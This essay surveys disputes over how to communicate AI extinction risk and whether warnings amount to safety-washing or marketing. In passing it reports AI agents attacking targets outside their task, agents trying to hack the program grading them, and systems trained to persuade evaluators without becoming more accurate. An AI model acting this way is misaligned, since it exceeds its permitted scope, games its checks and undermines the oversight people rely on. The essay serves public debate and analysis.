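# Alarm, Sober Framing and Safety-Washing in AI Risk Communication

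## What the dispute is about

Since 2023, many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. People who take that danger seriously disagree about how to talk about it. Some want blunt warnings of extinction because they think these will move the public to act. Others want sober language about specific dangers, which they expect officials and scientists to accept more readily. Critics of the industry see the warnings as marketing, because saying that AI could end the world implies that the companies' products are very powerful.

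A second dispute concerns safety-washing, a word that echoes "greenwashing". It means presenting a company, product or piece of research as safer than it is, or as doing more for safety than it does. Both disputes centre on the same few companies, because they issue many of the warnings and also sell AI that they say they build with care.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The basic case that AI poses such a risk starts with how developers make it. They train a modern system on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings until its outputs score well on some measure. The developers cannot fully predict what the system will do in situations that the training did not cover, and it may pursue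 something they never intended. That is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be a disaster in one that plans, persuades and writes software better than any person, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that nobody can switch off. The argument does not require AI to be conscious or to hate people.

Experiments support parts of this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for governments, call a system "misaligned" when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Sometimes this happens because developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. In other cases, a system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect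 a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control over AI: systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the access to do so. They report that experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

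The survey's conclusion that current systems lack the necessary abilities rests on evidence from before December 2025 and is now dated. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so he has an interest in the story. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The incident is good evidence that misaligned behaviour now occurs outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that people could not stop it.

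Many critics would rather discuss present harms, meaning harms that AI already causes or that people attribute to it, such as bias, job loss and damage to children's mental health. It is possible to discuss both present harms and future risks, and some of the best-known warnings cover both.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The stock image of AI risk in the press is the Terminator, the killer robot from films in which Skynet, a defence AI, turns on humanity. In 2023 a television presenter interviewing a worried researcher admitted to having that image in mind, according to the BBC's *AI threats*.

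On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Its signatories, who number 31,810, asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs in the same paragraph as the "loss of control of our civilization".

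The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. Among them were the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the technology. The organisers said they kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted those people to see how many others shared their concern. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misuse and misinformation as nearer dangers that governments should address at the same time as extinction risk.

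The language became blunter in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argued that sufficiently capable AI will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any person, would easily win the conflict. The book became a New York Times bestseller. A statement that the Future of Life Institute dates to the same month calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

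A year later the warnings came from inside the companies. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's intentions, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the endorsement by important staff who were staying at Anthropic was new. Days afterwards Amodei published the essay quoted above, which asks the industry to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023,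 when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but makes good sense now.

### Whether a warning is true and what it does

Arguments about warnings of AI risk often confuse whether a warning is true with how it affects the people who hear it. The evidence on the first question comes from studying AI systems and reasoning about what more capable ones would do, and the evidence on the second comes from polls and experiments on audiences. The answer to one doesn't settle the other. A false alarm might win votes for a sensible law, and an accurate warning might leave people so hopeless that they do nothing.

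Calling a claim about AI risk "sensational" can mean that it is false, that it exaggerates a real danger, or merely that it frightens people. Critics who see such claims as a sales pitch mostly mean that they exaggerate. When people who agree that AI is dangerous make this complaint about each other's claims, they usually mean that the claims are frightening. But a frightening warning may be accurate, as when a doctor tells a patient that a tumour is malignant.

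Warnings of extinction are frightening even at low odds, because the loss is so large. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance that everyone dies equals 80 million deaths on average, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Ordinary people seem to distinguish likelihood from severity. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 possible harms on both scales. Both groups rated existential harms as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as loss of privacy, and as much more severe. Voters rated both likelihood and severity higher than experts did. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist, and no opinion survey could settle that. The expert sample is also thin, because the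 team wrote to 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and only 120 agreed to take part. Hubinger's 10% is similarly limited, because it is one well-informed person's estimate and is not based on measurement.

Much of the argument over tone is about framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. Framing can change how an audience judges the issue. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, retell a case from the waste industry. In the decades after the Second World War, the phrase "resource recovery" lumped recycling together with burning rubbish. Recyclers pushed for "resource recovery and recycling" instead, which made the advantages of recycling easier to see, and their industry grew rapidly. This case alone cannot prove that the wording caused the growth, but it shows how two framings can describe the same facts.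 A speaker can also present the same AI danger as the end of humanity, a threat to national security or a failure of product testing. Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals and analysed about 1.8 million newspaper articles and tweets. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up is one of three main debates in which people contest each other's framings.

A warning can change an issue's salience, which is how high the public ranks it among the problems it considers important. Salience differs from worry, because someone may tell a pollster that AI is alarming and still leave it off a list of the country's main problems. A warning can also backfire, which means that it has the opposite of its intended effect. For example, it may lower support for safety measures because the audience decides that the speaker is a crank.

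People who issue warnings are poor judges of these effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares observes that the blunt camp and the moderate camp both hold their positions honestly, and that each also thinks its own style is better public relations. The moderates expect caution to keep them on good terms with academia, industry and government. The blunt camp thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a clear case. Either could be right, but a belief about persuasion should be tested on real audiences when it supports what its holder already wanted to say.

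### Where the two disputes meet

A company that warns that a technology is dangerous while building it invites doubts about its sincerity. Stephanie Hare, a researcher on AI ethics, told the BBC in 2023, "if you really think that, stop building it." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if careful companies stopped, the world would lose the benefits of AI or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of trying to bend regulation to its own advantage.

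Amodei's September essay is relevant to both disputes because it contains a warning and an offer. He warns that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also says Anthropic will give outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He wants governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

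Readers who distrust Amodei will discount both the warning and the offer in his essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that nobody can read the essay neutrally, because it looks like responsible leadership to people who think Amodei is one of the good executives and like more huckstering to everyone else. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

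Karpf's doubts about the evaluators have the same source. Supervisors can work inside banks because governments require them to be there and threaten heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if they earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before the fraud there came to light. He made this forecast within days of the offer, reasoning from incentives rather than from evidence that the evaluators had failed.

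Other critics went further that autumn. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) charged that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centers and AI in war while executives grow rich. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents impress investors, and Serazio (2026) made a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. In November, Amodei (2026) again set out the risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, alongside proposed principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

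A speaker's motive to exaggerate is a good reason not to take their word for a claim, but the claim may still be true. Similarly, the companies' safety work may be useful even though it also helps sell the product. In both cases, outsiders need evidence that does not depend on the company's word.

Some of the harshest judgments of the companies' safety work come from people who fully believe the warnings about AI. Coxon complained that the work at OpenAI and Anthropic is inadequate given the pressure the companies are under, though Stanciuc stressed that Coxon did not call it fake. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human intentions and is not clearly on track to find one. For anyone who shares that view, safety-washing adds to the danger, because people who think the companies have the problem under control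 have little reason to demand more of them.

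## The case for blunt warnings and the case for sober language

The best-known advocates of blunt warnings are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. Yudkowsky cofounded MIRI and Soares is its president. Both think AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Dario Amodei, who argues for sober language from inside the industry, also thinks AI could kill everyone, but he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. The disagreement over tone is therefore partly about how likely catastrophe is. It is also about how audiences react, which people can dispute even when they agree on the odds.

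### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy after shifting its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication. It wants to convince the major powers to shut down work on the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and it chose a blunt tone because that is so much to ask. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI expects compromise to weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it is useless. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that the alternative will kill everyone, including their own children.

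MIRI also chose to be blunt because many organisations are already diplomatic. It says that many of their staff agree with it in private but soften the message in public. It thinks audiences are numb to ordinary political speech and know when someone is manipulating them. MIRI accepts that officials may take it less seriously or stop inviting it for a while, and that it is probably making some mistakes.

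Part of the case for blunt warnings is moral. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a 2023 essay for TIME, that people hearing about the danger for the first time "deserve to hear, honestly," what stopping it would take. Someone who expects extinction but talks only about biased hiring software misleads the listener, even if talking about that does good. But this argument supports alarming language only from people who are alarmed themselves. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would be lying if they said that everyone will die.

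A mild request can also make a danger sound mild. Soares gives the example of SB 1047 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He describes the California bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI might cause extinction and to demand rules with real force. The early drafts had only a little force, the legislature removed it, and the governor vetoed the weakened bill.

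One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been milder. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance was saying it would protect established technology firms from newcomers. Soares took these remarks to mean that politicians had not understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He thinks listeners sensed something "fishy" because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for an annual report. He concedes that both he and the drafter read the veto as support for what they already believed, so the veto does not show which of them is right.

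Sceptics draw the same inference from mild requests. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked whether the people who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement really feared current systems or their immediate successors. If so, they wrote, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Soares would agree, but people can sincerely fear a disaster and still ask for less than would prevent it because they think they cannot get more. A mild request is therefore weak evidence that the speaker isn't worried. Soares's argument requires only that listeners take it as evidence, but one failed bill cannot establish that they do.

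### Whether blunt speech frees others to speak

People who fear AI may keep quiet because each believes the others would find the fear ridiculous. When somebody voices it, the others learn that their fear is shared, even if they learn nothing new about AI. Philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A blunt public statement can make a shared fear common knowledge. A hint works less well because listeners can't be sure the others understood it.

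Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years. Some of Soares's critics suspect that officials say such things because they think their supporters want to hear them. Soares cannot share all the details of these dinners, so outsiders cannot check.

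The requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are somewhat better evidence, because Soares also reports the failures. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly. The replies suggest that blunt talk does not automatically make a speaker lose the respect of security experts. They are weak evidence about the wider public, and people who think a book is silly often decline to comment.

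The resignations and warnings of September 2026 were a larger test of the common-knowledge argument. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Two days later, the news site Zeteo ran *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone soon, and reported that staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had spoken up after Coxon. The argument predicts this response, but Coxon resigned only weeks after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Fresh evidence of danger may have prompted staff to speak up as much as Coxon's candour did. Soares did not foresee the effect of the resignation. When Coxon asked him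 for advice beforehand, Soares suggested organising coworkers instead, and he now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored him.

A week after the resignation, Soares (2026) restated the book's claim for Zeteo's readers in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. He added that a weaker view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. As evidence, he links to Zeteo's list of nine names. The list shows that researchers can now say this in public, but only a survey could show how many believe it.

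### What sober speakers fear from alarm

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. By his account, the issue became culturally polarised and therefore gridlocked, and by 2025 politicians were making many decisions with AI's opportunities in mind rather than its risks, even as the real danger grew closer.

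The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "doomerism", Amodei's word for this style, works as a slur, and that calling people quasi-religious lowers their status without answering their arguments. The timing is also not enough to support the causal claim. A presidential election and growing competition with China fell in the same years, and either could have turned politicians towards AI's opportunities even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

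Amodei himself uses strong language. In the same essay he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, all working far faster than humans. He says a competent security official would probably call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". Sobriety, to him, means admitting uncertainty, tying claims to evidence and asking for no more than the evidence supports.

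Amodei therefore asks for limited rules now, and stronger ones if evidence of imminent, concrete danger appears. Within eight months of writing this, and after the attack on Hugging Face, he was asking the industry to slow down, so his approach can respond to events. But it works only if warning signs arrive well before the disaster, which MIRI doubts. MIRI writes in its strategy that nobody can really demonstrate the abilities that worry it most, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late".

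Extreme proposals also invite ridicule. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask why, if superintelligence is a plausible threat to humanity, governments don't bomb data centres and outlaw the chips that AI runs on. They expect most AI researchers to recoil, and conclude from this that those researchers don't believe in the threat. Soares, however, said in October 2026 that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing superintelligence. He compared this to American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites and said it was how "a nation treats a serious problem". His answer is consistent with his beliefs, but opponents can quote it to dismiss everything else he says.

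Campaigners know this risk. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, warns its volunteers in its *Communication Strategy* that a natural reaction to their message is to dismiss it as "crazy talk". It recommends citing surveys and leading scientists, using simple language and showing emotion. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that respectability may be overrated, "but credibility is not". Both groups think blunt speakers still need to be careful with facts.

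Officials also need specific measures to act on. The 2023 extinction statement named none. Its organiser, Dan Hendrycks, explained in the Columbia Journalism Review that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Leaving measures out let people who disagreed about remedies sign, but it gave worried officials no guidance on what to do. Richards and colleagues argue that concrete dangers such as surveillance, disinformation and manipulation are easier to regulate, because researchers have documented them and proposed solutions.

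Richards and colleagues add that governments pass only so many laws each year and that institutions have limited attention. This is the basis of the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They also think rules written for superintelligence may be bad rules for other purposes. Limits on publishing AI models make sense if the fear is an autonomous AI spreading across the internet, but the same limits could make AI less transparent and help large companies dominate the market. Some concrete measures serve both purposes, and they grant that keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command is one.

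### A small chance of a very large loss

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called stories about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. It also suggested that the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation.

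The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price developed the reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Price means his title as a slogan for the rule that the bigger the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He accuses the editors of ignoring this rule. He argues that they had no body of expertise that could justify dismissing the concerns of leading AI scientists, certainly not with the confidence that such stakes demand.

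Price compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about frozen seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000. Engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100, which for a crew of seven means 0.07 deaths per launch on average.

Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit, that the risk from AI should be no higher than the risk in commercial aviation. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, or 36.5 million a year. If three a year end in serious accidents, the rate is about 1 in 12 million, which Price rounds to 1 in 10 million. Even a 1 in 10 million chance that everyone dies means 800 expected deaths. To match the 0.07 expected deaths of a shuttle launch, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 114 billion.

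Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe this finely. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise expert estimates. If the experts disagree, he puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger, because their mistake would do far more harm. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, similarly asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

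One objection to this argument is that if any chance of an enormous gain or loss outweighs ordinary considerations, anyone who invents a big enough story can dictate what others do. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward for it. Price accepts the objection as reasonable for tiny probabilities, but says it is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

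Richards and colleagues raise a related objection, comparing the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which the infinite loss of going to hell makes belief in God the safe choice however unlikely God is. But eight billion deaths is a finite loss, so a small enough probability makes it negligible. They call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" without giving a number. If they mean 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is eight million deaths, and if they mean 1 in a billion, it is eight. Their argument that attention is limited is stronger, because an hour of an official's time might save more lives if used on something else.

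The size of a risk is not enough to decide what to do about it. A precaution is worth taking if the harm it prevents on average is greater than its cost. This means d × L > C, or equivalently d > C / L, where L is the loss, C is the cost of the precaution, and d is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a research programme uses money that could have saved 80 lives elsewhere, and that a worldwide halt to AI development would delay new medicines and so lead to ten million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the research is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 100 million, and the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than 1 in 800. A person who puts the whole risk at 1 in 10,000 should probably fund the research but should oppose the halt, because it could lower the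 risk by at most 1 in 10,000. A person with Soares's odds should favour both if they would work.

Price's argument is therefore a good answer to the advice to stop talking about extinction. It supports MIRI's demand for a shutdown only if the probability of extinction is fairly high, and it gives no reason to prefer a blunt tone to a sober one. Soares does not rely on small probabilities anyway. When asked in October 2026 whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone within ten years, he said it looked that way to him.

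### False alarms and the case of GPT-2

Anyone who follows Price's rule will issue many warnings of disasters that never happen. The sober camp worries that each false alarm makes the public less willing to listen to the next warning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that claims of imminent human-level AI may lead to "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when such AI does arrive. He adds that these claims made governments want the technology and use it in war while it was still unreliable.

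When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, how much trust the speaker should lose depends on how confident they were. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be reliable or to be an alarmist, whose warnings come true only once in a thousand times. If the speaker gives a 10% chance of disaster and nothing happens, the listener's trust should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because a reliable speaker's 10% warnings also don't come true nine times in ten. If the speaker instead gives a 90% chance, trust should fall to about 9%. Real audiences may not reason like this, and may treat a careful warning the same as a reckless one.

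That seems to have happened with GPT-2, the usual example of a false alarm about AI. GPT-2 was a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam, but did not mention extinction. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

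OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not contain the words "too dangerous to release", though many people remember OpenAI describing the model that way. In 2019, a critic writing for the online magazine The Gradient had already noted a flurry of press coverage in those terms. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed the phrase to OpenAI in quotation marks. OpenAI had hedged carefully, but the hedges disappeared in the retelling. The case suggests that sober wording protects a speaker less than its advocates hope.

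OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August 2019, and the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, reported that OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also cited an experiment by Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, so the 72% figure overstates what the model could do unaided.

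For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. These people showed little technical understanding, and the researchers think media attention had drawn their interest. If so, the publicity around the warning briefly attracted potential misusers to the model.

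When OpenAI published the full model, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and other ideologies. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could miss some misuse. Solaiman and colleagues say state-backed groups are hard to monitor and several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

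The lack of harm was probably due to GPT-2 not being useful enough to spammers and propagandists. Solaiman and colleagues note that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of it without close human supervision. The delay is a less likely explanation, because other groups could already build such a model and one had published a similar version. OpenAI overestimated a near-term danger but said openly that it might be doing so. The digital rights group EFF made a fairer criticism at the time, that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up.

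GPT-2 does not seem to have badly damaged the credibility of such warnings, judging by the response in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos because of its skill at hacking. Commentators brought up GPT-2, and one professor of cybersecurity called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". But according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, German banks consulted the authorities and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. This time there was evidence from outside the company. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also noted that Mythos had faced very weak defences.

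Anthropic later released Mythos with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called it the same routine as in 2019 and said the company had "played the media like a fiddle". His reaction shows that some people stop listening to repeated warnings, while the banks' reaction suggests that a past false alarm matters less when the new warning comes with test results. We can't tell from either reaction what would have happened if OpenAI had never withheld GPT-2.

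Predictions with dates are riskier for a speaker's credibility than those without. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Soares's ten years end in 2036. Amodei uses more sober language but has the nearest deadline, September 2027, for his warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a member of the AI safety community proposed that if life in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, people should ask whether the disaster will always seem imminent.

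Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this trap by predicting the outcome but not the route. Soares compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top player. He would be sure of losing but wouldn't know which piece would deliver checkmate. In a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on the forum LessWrong, one critic called this reasoning a cop-out, because forecasters usually find the near future easier to predict. Someone replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. The reply shows that such forecasts are possible, but people trust climate forecasts because of a long record of measurements, and forecasts about Carlsen because of thousands of recorded games, and there is no such record for superintelligence. A prediction without dates is also hard to discredit, but the lack of dates means it can't earn much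 trust by coming true early.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Better evidence could change minds on these questions:

- How likely is a catastrophe, and how soon? At 50% within ten years, gradual reform looks reckless. At 1 in 10,000, a worldwide halt looks far too expensive.
- Will clear evidence of danger arrive while there is still time to act on it? Amodei's plan of limited rules first depends on this, and MIRI expects the opposite.
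- Do frightening messages raise support for safety measures, or do they make people dismiss the speaker? Experiments on audiences can test this directly.
- How many officials and researchers privately fear extinction and would say so if others did? Anonymous surveys could measure the gap between private and public views better than stories about dinners.
- Did the warnings of 2023 and 2024 cause the political backlash, or would it have happened anyway?
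- Do modest laws prepare the way for stronger ones, or do they let politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem?
- Does talk of extinction take attention away from present harms, or does it make people more concerned about AI in general?
- After a warning comes to nothing, how much less do people heed the next one, and does it help if the first speaker admitted to being unsure?

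## Whether extinction warnings are a sales pitch

People who call the extinction warnings a sales pitch disagree about how AI companies gain from them. Some think a frightening product sounds like a powerful one, which attracts customers and investors. Others think the companies want governments to decide that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to build. Still others think talk of extinction distracts reporters and regulators from the damage AI does now. These explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a company needs new laws if it wants to shut out its rivals, but not if it only wants to sound impressive.

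### Danger as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant critics outside the industry who believed companies' boasts about their products but called the results sinister. Richard Seymour applied the word to insiders in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Seymour argues that saying AI could end humanity implies that it is important enough to deserve enormous investment. In his view, the danger even becomes a reason to build AI, because conscientious people feel they must build it before reckless people do.

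Seymour doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe everything they say. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, similarly writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, it "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Marx is more suspicious and doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where its technology is going.

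But a company can advertise power without mentioning danger. A model that designs cancer drugs sounds as capable as one that designs plagues, and it scares fewer customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The ones he describes promote AI for organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. In their television advertising, AI companies seem to prefer reassurance. Investors may react differently, and Jacobin points out that the warnings haven't hurt business, though business might have grown even faster without them.

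Calling a warning criti-hype also assumes that its claims about AI's power are exaggerated, which needs a separate argument. Seymour's is that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that people who warn about AI first describe a model's regular outputs as "goals" and then treat those goals as real causes inside it. However, the case for danger is about what AI systems do, and a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not it wants anything. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the victims had the same problem whether or not the agents had goals in Seymour's sense.

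### Danger as a reason to shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules meant to restrain it to work in its favor. Jacobin is a socialist magazine, but this version of the charge is most popular among people who oppose regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made it in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrows an old comparison to Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling drink illegally. Andreessen's bootleggers are the AI executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups. He invests in start-ups, so he has an interest here too.

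US government officials took up the argument. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". J.D. Vance has made similar remarks about regulation protecting established firms.

The economics behind the charge are sound, since regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $10 million a year on tests and audits. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. But a law that exempts small developers would burden only the large ones. We can therefore infer little about a company's motives from its call for regulation until we know which rules it wants.

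Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone who proposed the rules was sincere. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who want regulation to reduce existential risk hadn't thought much about how capture might undermine that regulation. Ngo made this criticism as someone who shares their concern about the risk.

Some companies may not want the rules they ask for. An essay quoted in *AIs and alignment with human values* says OpenAI lobbied for less regulation while publicly advocating more government involvement. The claim is secondhand, but if it is right, it fits the advertising charge better than the capture charge. OpenAI would look responsible without accepting any restrictions, whereas a company that wants regulation to protect it from rivals needs the laws to pass.

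### Danger as a change of subject

Marx thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Seymour also says that what he calls an extinction fantasy distracts from real damage. Experiments on audiences could test whether warnings distract people in this way. Such a distraction would be equally harmful whether or not it was deliberate.

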